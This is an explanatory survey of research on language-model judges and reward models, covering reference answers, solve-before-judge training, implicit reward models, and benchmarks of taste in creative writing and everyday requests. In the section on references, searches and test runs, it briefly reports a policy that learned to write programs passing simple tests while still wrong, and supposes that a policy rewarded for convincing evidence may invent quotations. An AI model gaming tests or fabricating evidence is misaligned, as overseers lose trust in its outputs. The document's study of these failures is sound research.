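*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this more thoroughly, using experts to determine which answers were correct. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions and a worked answer to each, which took about an hour per question. One question asks how a two-year lease of telephones affects a customer's accounts for 2023. The lease starts on 1 April 2023, with $3,000 due at once and $9,000 due in each of the next two Marches. The accounting standard IFRS 16 allows a simplified treatment for low-value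 items, which spreads the $21,000 total evenly at $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense for that year is $7,875. An answer that gave the $3,000 paid in 2023 as the expense would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the rule.

The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. They first had to correct the reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, because 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

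Six language models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 answers received three human verdicts. An answer with any wrong part counted as wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict, then used five of the models as judges. Each judge graded the answers with no reference answer, then with a reference it had written itself, and then with a human-written reference.

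The table shows how well the judges' choices between a right and a wrong answer agreed with the experts' verdicts. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With two options, a kappa of 0.30 means about 65% agreement, and a kappa of 0.92 means about 96%. The conversion is approximate because each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

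| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
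| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with the experts much less on questions it had answered wrongly, and Phi-4 did no better than guessing. With the human reference, GPT-4o's agreement on the same questions rose from 0.30 to 0.83 (last column). GPT-4o could evidently read and compare the answers but lacked the correct result, so grading difficulty is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower agreement.

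A judge's own reference answer helped when it was right and usually hurt when it was wrong. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.86 with a correct reference and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 with a wrong one. A judge that has written down a wrong result tends to grade answers by comparing them with it.

The correctness of a reference also mattered more than who wrote it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' kappa for single answers was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference, and only 0.21 with references that people had altered to contain an error. In a few cases, a judge noticed the error and overruled the reference, but mostly the judges rejected correct answers because they didn't match the altered reference.

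Krumdick and colleagues also tested the five reward models with the highest RewardBench scores, without giving them a reference. Some did about as well as simple formulas that count the words an answer shares with the expert's.

These judges date from 2024 or shortly before. A current model could answer many more of the 200 questions and, if the pattern in the table still holds, would judge more of them well. But developers most need a judge for problems at the limit of what their models can do, and a judge of similar ability often can't solve those.

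### Learning to check without learning to solve

None of this shows that a judge must be able to solve the problems it judges. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this isn't necessary for the kind of judge in which judging and solving should be hardest to separate.

This is the implicit reward model of Direct Preference Optimization, whose score is

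score = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

The constant β only sets the scale. The model can raise an answer's score only by becoming more likely to write that answer, so learning to recognise correct answers seems to require learning to produce them. Other researchers had suggested that this is one reason implicit reward models often rank answers less accurately than explicit ones, which have a separate scoring layer.

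By the theorem, an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by at least a margin δ, while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). For example, suppose that training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 10, leaves the incorrect ones alone, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The rescaling changes all scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gaps between them. If β is 1, each correct answer scores ln 10, or about 2.3, above each incorrect one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap gives the correct answer a 91% chance of being preferred.

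Now suppose the starting model had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer. After training, the chance is about one in 100 million. The model judges perfectly, but in practice it will never solve the problem.

The proof shows that such a judge can exist, but not whether ordinary training would find it. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. To check a proposed route, one only has to confirm that it visits each point once and that each step follows an existing link. No known method finds such routes quickly in every large network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

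The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of routes in which only one route was a valid cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, and an explicit one picked it 98.0% of the time. When the researchers asked the implicit model to write routes itself, it produced no valid cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

This is compatible with the finance results because a Hamiltonian cycle contains everything needed to check it, like the full line-up in the Zebra puzzle, while checking the figure of $7,875 requires an accounting rule that the answer doesn't include. Pythia had also trained on correctly labelled examples of this exact check, whereas the finance judges were general models following a prompt. A judge doesn't need to be able to solve a problem if there is a simpler way to check an answer and the judge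 has learned it. Many questions about finance, medicine or law have no such check for someone who has only the question and the answer.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to a heavier reliance on exact wording. After training on general preference data, implicit models usually ranked answers less accurately than explicit ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. But they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. That may be why Liu and colleagues found implicit models slightly ahead on RM-Bench, which includes both subjects.

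### Judging badly what one can solve

Being able to solve a problem isn't always enough to judge answers to it, either. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models the same questions twice, once to answer and once to judge a pair of answers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, three of the correctness tests in Preference Proxy Evaluations. Better solvers were generally better judges, with a correlation of 0.90 across the 12 models between the average share of questions solved and average judging accuracy. Yet the models misjudged between 13.9% and 37.3% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

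The table gives results for four of the models, in percent. The two whose names start with R1 are versions of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. The column for unsolved questions is calculated from the other figures, which are assumed to cover the same questions.

| Test | Model | Solved | Judged correctly | Of those solved | Of those not solved | With the true answer given |
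| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 68 | 94.1 |
| MATH | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88.1 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 72 | 90.4 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-32B | 74.8 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 68 | 95.7 |
| MATH | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 91.2 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 94 | 96.3 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 51.0 | 55.5 | 49 | 75.2 |
| GPQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.6 | 46.1 | 52.8 | 36 | 73.4 |
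| GPQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 46.1 | 56.3 | 62.7 | 51 | 92.8 |
| GPQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.7 | 66.0 | 75.5 | 42 | 92.6 |

On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B judged about equally well whether or not it had solved the problem. A solution to a maths problem usually shows its steps, and a judge can sometimes spot a bad step without knowing the answer. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, none of the four models judged better than chance on questions it had not solved, and two did clearly worse than chance. A judge that has reached a wrong answer may prefer the candidate that made the same mistake, though some of these failures could also be replies without a usable verdict.

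R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the clearest example of a model that is better at solving problems but not at judging answers. It answered almost twice as many GPQA questions correctly as Qwen2.5-7B but was no better at choosing between two answers to those questions.

Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers measured solving. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone scores 25%. If Qwen2.5-7B knew some answers and guessed the rest, about 70% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, which would explain why it couldn't judge those questions. On MATH, where a lucky guess is much less likely, Qwen2.5-7B still misjudged a third of the problems it had solved.

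In one of those problems, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2), and the sum is 10. One candidate answer gave 10. The other also found that f(8) = 2, but then halved the original x-coordinate, which gave the point (2, 2) and a sum of 4. Qwen2.5-7B got 10 when asked to solve the problem, but as a judge it approved the steps that led to 4 and marked the point (8, 2) as an error. It had commented on each candidate's steps without working out the point itself.

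Sun and colleagues write that judging accuracy rises to around 95% when the prompt includes the true answer. That holds for the larger models, but the two small models in their table average only about 83% over the three tests, even though the task is then little more than matching two results.

### Writing out a solution first

Sun and colleagues' training method, Solve-to-Judge (S2J), makes the judge write its own solution before it evaluates the candidate responses. During reinforcement learning, the judge earns 0.5 points if its solution matches the known answer and another 0.5 if its verdict is right. For creative writing and other tasks without a known answer, a separate scalar reward model helps assess the judge's solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 response pairs and compared it with versions trained with only one of the two rewards.

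| Reward in training | Solved questions judged wrongly (%) | Accuracy on PPE correctness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the starting model) | 37.3 | 56.7 |
| Correct solution only | 44.5 | 53.4 |
| Correct verdict only | 30.4 | 62.5 |
| Both | 21.1 | 65.5 |

The share of solved questions that the judge misjudged fell by 16.2 percentage points, a relative drop of a little over two fifths. Average accuracy over four reward-model benchmarks rose from 66.9% to 72.7%. Rewarding only solving made the model a worse judge, so practice at solving doesn't carry over to judging unless training also rewards the verdict.

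The method's contribution may be smaller than 16.2 points. The starting model was prompted to compare the two responses first, while the S2J judge is prompted to solve the problem first, and that change alone could account for some of the improvement. Sun and colleagues also rank methods by how much each lowers the error of its own starting model, which favours methods that start from a worse model. RM-R1, a rival judge built on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ends at 23.6%, close to S2J's 21.1%.

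Writing out a solution should help a generative reward model because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it reads or writes. In the lease example, a judge that has written "$10,500 a year" can use that figure in its next step, and by the time it reaches a verdict, it can compare the candidates with $7,875. If the judge gives its verdict first, any calculation it writes afterward cannot change that verdict.

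A scalar reward model can't write down a figure like $10,500, so it has to do any calculation of its own within a single pass. It can still check steps that the answer spells out. The explicit reward model in the Hamiltonian-cycle experiment was a scalar model, and it was right 98% of the time. But if the answer contains only a result, or uses a method that is wrong from the start, the judge needs a separate derivation to compare it with, which a scalar model can't write.

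Models that reason at length before replying have even more room to work through a problem before judging it. As a judge, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B by 20 percentage points on MATH, 10 on GPQA and 8 on MMLU-Pro. Of the two smaller models, the reasoning model did better by 16 points on MATH and 1 on MMLU-Pro, but worse by 5 on GPQA. The reasoning models' lead on JudgeBench was also smallest on knowledge questions.

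When a judge solves the problem first, its verdict also depends more on whether it can solve the problem. Krumdick and colleagues found that using its own answer as a reference made GPT-4o's verdicts worse on questions it had answered incorrectly. A developer who adds this step can expect better verdicts on problems the judge can solve, and possibly worse ones on problems it cannot.

### Claims that reasoning can't settle

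Thinking for longer can lead a judge to the answer to a maths problem, because the problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. But a judge that never learned the year two countries signed a treaty, or learned the wrong one, can't derive it. Reasoning might rule out an answer that contradicts itself, for instance by naming a signatory who had died by then, but it can't confirm the right year.

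The GPQA results suggest that the judge lacked information of this kind, though some of those questions also involve calculation. When the prompt included the true answer, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's judging accuracy rose by 27 points on GPQA and by only 3 on MATH. For that model, long reasoning already provided most of the benefit of seeing the true answer in mathematics, but much less of it in science.

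Sources can also make up for a lack of expertise in people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, two of the researchers graded answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. With these sources, grading no longer required specialised legal knowledge, and the two graders agreed closely (kappa of 0.88). A language-model judge agreed with the human verdicts on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. Most disagreements occurred because the judge was too strict. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because they were accurate but not specific enough, and accepted only 3% of those that people rejected.

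For longer professional work, a judge may need a list of what to look for as well as the facts. *FrontierFinance* (2026) compared a judge's scores for financial tasks with experts' grades. The correlation was 0.204 when the judge had only a general prompt and 0.627 when it had a rubric, a written guide to what earns marks. Someone without financial expertise wrote the general prompt, which may have lowered the first correlation. Human graders using the same rubric still did far better than the judge, with a correlation of 0.965 between their scores and the lead expert's.

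*VADE* (2026) reports much closer agreement for a judge that had scoring criteria, a reference analysis and the supporting evidence. Two reviewers, one with a background in finance and one in law, graded 60 answers using the same material. They agreed with the judge on 96.7% of 632 points, but they passed most of the points, so even a judge that passed every one would have agreed with them on 91.9%. They agreed with the judge on 81.7% of whole answers, which pass only if every point does. The paper doesn't compare this judge with one that lacked the evidence, so it isn't clear how much the evidence contributed.

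Experts in some fields may see grading as something other than comparing an answer with a source. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and had another model grade their answers. Its grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The paper concludes that deciding a case is an act of interpretation. If so, a model judge could have every relevant statute and still weigh the arguments differently from a panel of lawyers.

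### A reference answer, a search or a test run

A reference answer works best when the question has a settled answer and many responses to it need judging. That is the usual situation in training, where the policy may answer the same prompt thousands of times, so the cost of an hour of an expert's time is spread over thousands of verdicts. Someone has to verify the reference, since a wrong one can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that an expert can check an answer written by a model instead of writing a new one, with only a modest loss of agreement. But they warn that judges are more likely to accept their own wrong answers when they grade with references they wrote themselves.

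Nobody can prepare references for questions that users haven't asked yet. If the answer to such a question depends on facts, a judge with a search tool can look for a source itself. Search suits claims whose truth changes over time and long answers that make many separate claims, which no single reference would cover. But the judge then has to find the right page and decide whether to trust it, and sometimes no good source exists. The judge should be able to answer "can't tell", because if it must pick one of two answers, it has to guess when the search fails.

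Running a program is usually a better way to judge it than reading it, but a test run covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Wen and colleagues' policy learned to write programs that passed the simplest tests but were still wrong. A judge can also use code to do arithmetic, such as the division in the lease example, although the result won't show which accounting rule applies.

Some problems, such as checking a new mathematical argument, may have no reference answer, no source and nothing to run. The judge then has to follow the argument itself, and the developer can make this easier by asking the policy for answers that are simpler to check. The policy could give the whole line-up instead of one word, show each step of a calculation, or quote the passage that supports a claim. The judge would still have to check the quotation against the original, because a policy rewarded for convincing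 evidence may learn to invent it.

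## Do reward models judge taste better than facts?

A judge could also fail in the opposite way, by reliably spotting errors but failing to predict which of two error-free answers people would prefer. A high score on RewardBench 2 can't rule this out, because almost every rejected answer in it has something plainly wrong with it. Tests on creative writing and everyday requests come closer to measuring taste alone. Scores on these tests look low, probably largely because people disagree with one another, and the most striking result is unreliable.

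### Writing with the errors removed

Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench in *Beyond Correctness*. It contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, written in response to requests for 51 kinds of writing in eight genres, from fiction to meeting minutes. One request is for a poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard.

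Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or clear failures to follow the request. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same answer, the scores differed by at least 1 point, and the lengths weren't too different.

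The researchers tested seven reward models and 14 prompted judges. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of all seven reward models and four of the prompted judges. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Type | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
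| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | Prompted | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| o3 (high) | Prompted | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The scalar models average 52.7% across the two languages, and the 14 prompted judges average 53.9%. Ying and colleagues call both averages indistinguishable from chance and contrast them with the best generative model's 81.8%. They conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors and that judging taste may require a model to reason in words first.

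Judges differ in ways the averages don't show. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, more than 12 points above chance, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Doubao-1.5-Pro's score is even further from chance.

### Does the 81.8% hold up?

The 81.8% score comes from one model in one language. The other two generative models score 56.8% and 62.5% in English, and RM-Mistral-7B, which writes no reasoning, does as well as the better of them. Among the prompted judges, o3 reasons at length and scores below chance, while Doubao-1.5-Pro has the highest English score without reasoning at length.

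*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by a second team, gives RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B an English score of 59.8%, 22 points below the original 81.8%. Its score for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B is 57.4%, within a point of the original, so a general difference in the test setup is unlikely to explain the gap. The paper's highest score, 63.2%, is for the team's own judge, which compares answers against a list of criteria written for each request. The team had an interest in its rivals scoring low, but until someone explains the difference, 81.8% is a poor basis for any claim about reasoning.

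The order of the texts might explain part of this result. When the second team swapped the two answers, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one instruction-following test fell from 81.8% to 69.9% (the match with the other 81.8% is a coincidence). On five other tests, the change was under 8 points. Ying and colleagues don't report swapping the texts, so if the preferred text was usually in the position the model favours, its score would be too high. Position can strongly affect judgments of taste. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), judges chose which of two stories was more creative, and some defaulted to one position when the text was scrambled.

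The scalar average has problems too. AceMath-7B is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure to judge prose is weak evidence about reward models in general. Its English scores also match Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models would rarely agree so closely, so one row is probably a copying error. Leaving out AceMath raises the scalar average only from 52.7% to 53.6%. But if neither of these English rows can be trusted, only two scalar models remain in English, and they average 57.9%.

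Ying and colleagues also emphasise that accuracy varies widely between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures are scores on Chinese poetry, and they fit a total of about 11 pairs, with two and nine judged correctly. A judge that guessed would get at most two or at least nine right about 7% of the time. The paper says each category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but 51 categories would need 1,020 Chinese pairs and there are only 600.

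The roughly 23 pairs of English scripts give somewhat better evidence of a real weakness. Thirteen of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on them, and three scored 17.4%. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such low scores, though the judges may all have gotten the same few unusual pairs wrong.

Even the comparison between reward models and prompted judges is uncertain. In Chinese non-fiction, the reward models' scores are consistent with a test set of 47 pairs and the prompted judges' scores with one of 59, so the two groups apparently weren't tested on the same set.

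### What the low scores show

The pairs aren't a pure test of taste, because a judge that favors longer texts may have an advantage. The paper describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of the gap, though the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs and also describes them as matched for length.

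Some objective faults probably also remain in the texts. Under the scoring guide, a text could get a 1 for awkward word choice or even for being in the wrong language, and the median score of the rejected Chinese texts was 1. Such faults should make the test easier, which makes the reward models' low scores more surprising. But Ying and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed, so we don't know how high a perfect judge would score.

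Even so, judges without special training in creative writing are mostly poor at predicting these annotators' choices. Apart from the disputed 81.8%, their English scores range from about 46% to 69%. These scores are evidence that the models judge taste poorly, but they don't show that the same models are good at detecting errors. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 61% on the checkable answers in Preference Proxy Evaluations and 53.1% on English writing here, both unimpressive results. Ying and colleagues contrast the writing scores with scores of around 95% on the original RewardBench, where a judge could often find the right answer without checking it.

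### Everyday requests

In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) selected 10,794 Chatbot Arena votes on creative or everyday requests that didn't call for technical accuracy. Two annotators looked at 50 of the answer pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. The researchers also built DailyBench, a benchmark for ranking language models, from 522 of these requests.

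They tested seven reward models on votes held out from the same collection. The table compares the average accuracy on these votes with the RewardBench 2 score, both in percent.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Subjective votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 68.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
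| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 68.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 64.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 59.0 | 62.3 |

The reward models' scores span 25 points on RewardBench 2 but less than 9 points on the votes. Jia and colleagues take this to mean that no single ranking of answers exists for subjective requests. In their view, people split roughly 70 to 30, and a reward model can at best learn what the majority likes.

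The difference between the two scales would explain much of the shrinkage. RewardBench 2 scores can range from about 25% for guessing to nearly 100%, but scores on the votes can range only from 50% to an agreement ceiling of perhaps 75%. The seven models cover 45% to 79% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling on RewardBench 2, and 40% to 75% on the votes. If the agreement ceiling were 80%, they would cover 33% to 62% on the votes. So these models may be nearly as good at predicting taste as at the mostly objective tasks in RewardBench 2. The two sets of scores also correlate at 0.82, and the same three models lead on both.

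A score near 70% doesn't show that every pair splits people 70 to 30, since people may agree on some pairs and split evenly on others.

To look for a common standard, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write possible reasons for preferring each answer in a pair. An algorithm then sorted the reasons into two groups by similarity of meaning. The groups were unrelated to which answer had won, which fits the researchers' observation that some users want detail and others want brevity. But the algorithm may have sorted the reasons by subject or some other feature unrelated to winning. Many people must share some preferences, because a reward model can predict 68.7% of votes without any information about the voter.

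### Asking users what they want

As a remedy, Jia and colleagues propose giving the judge the user's criteria along with the request. They trained customizable reward models (CRMs) on pairs of answers that each appeared twice, once with GPT-4o's reasons for preferring the first answer and once with its reasons for preferring the second. The correct choice was different each time, so the model had to use the criteria.

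The table shows accuracy in percent on topics held out from training. For the last column, the researchers replaced some of the criteria for the losing answer with ones that favoured the winning answer.

| Judge | Criteria favouring the winner | Criteria favouring the loser | Loser's criteria, some replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, no criteria | 59.5 | 40.5 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 78.6 | 67.9 |
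| GPT-4.1 | 95.7 | 89.3 | 72.1 |
| CRM-4B | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.5 |

GPT-4.1 was about 6 points less accurate when the criteria favoured the answer the original voter had rejected. It evidently sometimes judged answers by what people generally like, despite the instructions. CRM-4B, a trained version of Qwen3-4B, had no such bias.

These accuracies overstate how well the method would work for a real user. GPT-4o wrote the criteria after seeing both answers, so they describe differences it had already found. A user who asks for "something warm and not too long" hasn't seen the answers and may not know which differences will matter. The test shows that a judge can match a description to an answer, which is much easier than predicting what someone will like.

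A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it sees both answers together. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model to score each answer separately with the Bradley–Terry loss, its average accuracy over five versions of the test fell from 95.6% to 71.1%. They suggest that a criterion such as "detailed" is hard to turn into an absolute score because an answer is detailed only by comparison with another.

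The criteria had a large effect on rankings of language models. In the default ranking, judged by Skywork's reward model, DeepSeek-R1 came first of 12 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last. They kept those places when CRM-4B judged by depth and detail, but swapped them when it judged by concision. A developer who relied on the default ranking would be choosing a model much as someone who likes long answers would.

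*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) puts the preference into the request instead. Language models wrote four answers to each task in different styles, then wrote a request to suit each answer. For a definition of armed robbery, one request calls for precise legal wording and another calls for wording suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models preferred the suitable answer in 70.0% of pairs and picked it out of all four 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

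On the writing tasks, a scalar model from Skywork scored 67.7% and a prompted Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.4% in its best setup. Ying and colleagues found the reverse, though the prompted model here hadn't been trained as a judge the way RM-R1 was.

When a user states a preference, the judge can also check whether an answer follows it, without predicting anyone's taste. A long, chatty answer is a matter of taste if the user only asked for a definition, but it fails to follow instructions if the user asked for one terse sentence. Stated criteria therefore turn some questions of preference into questions of correctness, but only those that users can put into words.

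### Stories and upvotes

Training on one kind of preference can help as well. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories from 2023 or later, and the training set has 43,827 pairs of older stories. In each pair, the story with more upvotes is labelled as preferred.

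Upvotes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the two totals had to differ by at least 25%. The winner also had to be the newer story, because an older one has had more time to collect votes. Finally, they removed pairs until the longer story won about as often as the shorter one. A small reward model trained on the filtered pairs did better than versions trained on far larger but less carefully filtered sets. Those versions levelled off at 65% to 70%.

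The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the upvotes on 73% of the test pairs. Scalar and generative reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, trained on LitBench, both reached 78%. Training the generative model to produce explanations like GPT-4.1's before its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%.

Despite that drop, reasoning may still help models judge stories. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges trained to reason were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, and reinforcement learning helped more than imitating written explanations. The order reversed when the judges supplied the reward for training a policy. But another language model measured that outcome, so the result may reflect that model's preferences more than readers'.

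Fein and colleagues also tested their scalar reward model against human judgments. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the stories the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 workers judged each pair, and they chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

This is a small effect for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. It isn't directly comparable with the 78%, because an upvote total combines many readers' choices, which makes it easier to predict than one person's choice. The stories may also have been very similar, since two closely related models wrote them. Still, a developer who used the reward model to select stories would please readers only slightly more often.

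The specialised model's advantage also disappeared on other material. It scored 47%, 48%, 50%, 54% and 67% on five writing-quality tests made up largely of edited or machine-written text. The 54% was on writing from Chatbot Arena, where voters presumably have different tastes from Reddit's readers. A specialised preference model can beat a general one by about 5 points when the readers and texts resemble its training data, but these results give little sign that it has learned to recognise good writing in general.

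### When people split 60 to 40

If 60 of 100 readers prefer poem A and the other 40 prefer poem B, the accuracy of a judge that always picks A depends on what the label records. If the label is one reader's vote, the judge will be right 60% of the time, which is the agreement ceiling, the highest accuracy any judge can reach. If the label is the majority's choice, the judge will be right every time, even though 40 readers disagree with it.

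A small panel often misjudges which text most readers prefer. If 60% of readers prefer text A to text B, a majority of three randomly chosen readers will still prefer B about 35% of the time. WritingPreferenceBench accepts a two-to-one vote, though it also requires a gap between the two texts' scores, which should remove many pairs that divide readers evenly.

A more informative test is whether the judge predicts how the votes split. If 60% of votes favour A, a judge that scores A 0.41 higher than B matches the split, because the Bradley–Terry model converts that gap to a 60% chance that A is preferred. A gap of 2.2 converts to a 90% chance. Judges with either gap pick A and have the same accuracy, but the average log loss on these votes is 0.67 for the first judge and 0.98 for the second. Benchmarks that report only accuracy can't detect the second judge's overconfidence.

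If 60 of 100 readers prefer response A, which rhymes, to response B, which doesn't, a best-of-N system that uses a single score would return A to all 100, even if its judge predicts the split perfectly. Whether criteria could help the other 40 depends on why readers disagree. If the 60 always like rhyme and the 40 never do, a judge given each reader's preference could be right every time. If every reader would instead choose A on six days out of ten, information about the reader wouldn't help. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from one vote per pair, which is what Chatbot Arena provides. They would have to ask the same people again.

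## Can one model be trained to do both?

Several teams have trained a single model to judge both preference and correctness, and the best of these models beats the leading judges of 2024 at both tasks. The most direct evidence on whether the two tasks conflict comes from Zhang and colleagues, who published the generative reward model Mix-GRM in March 2026. They trained otherwise similar judges to reason in different ways and compared them on both tasks.

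### How Mix-GRM works

Zhang and colleagues started from the idea that the two jobs call for different reasoning. To choose between two travel guides, a judge should consider many qualities, such as tone, detail and relevance. To check a proof, it should follow one line of argument to the end. They built both habits into one model in five steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, writes ordinary evaluations of response pairs and breaks each one into three to five units. A unit consists of a principle (such as following the instruction), a judgment of how well the two answers meet it, and a verdict on that point.
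2. For the "breadth" form, the language model merges the units from several independent evaluations of the same pair, removes duplicates and drops the rarest principles.
3. For the "depth" form, it first solves the task itself. It then keeps about three principles at most and rewrites the judgments in the light of its solution.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, learns to imitate about 9,000 of these evaluations. It sees the breadth form for preference tasks and the depth form for correctness tasks.
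5. The smaller model then goes through RLVR on another 21,000 response pairs. It earns a positive reward if its final verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The form of its reasoning doesn't affect the reward.

In one example from the paper, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. One answer is detailed but in English, and the other is in Japanese. The breadth form had language as one of its principles, so it detected that the English answer was in the wrong language. The depth form focused on the historical content and chose the English answer.

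The second example is a chemistry question about which of several reactions is most likely. The depth form worked out the correct reaction, in which zinc displaces silver, and chose the answer that gave it. The breadth form preferred a longer answer that went through every option but picked an impossible reaction.

### How large is the conflict?

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on breadth evaluations only, one on depth evaluations only, and a baseline on evaluations with neither structure. They pooled the tasks from five reward-model benchmarks and sorted them into preference and correctness tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

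| Evaluations used in training | Preference, before RLVR | Correctness, before RLVR | Preference, after RLVR | Correctness, after RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary (baseline) | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Before RLVR, the models show the expected trade-off, but it is small. Compared with the baseline, the breadth model gains 1.1 points on preference and loses 2.0 on correctness. The depth model gains 0.6 on correctness and loses 2.3 on preference. The mixed model does slightly better than the breadth model on preference and the depth model on correctness.

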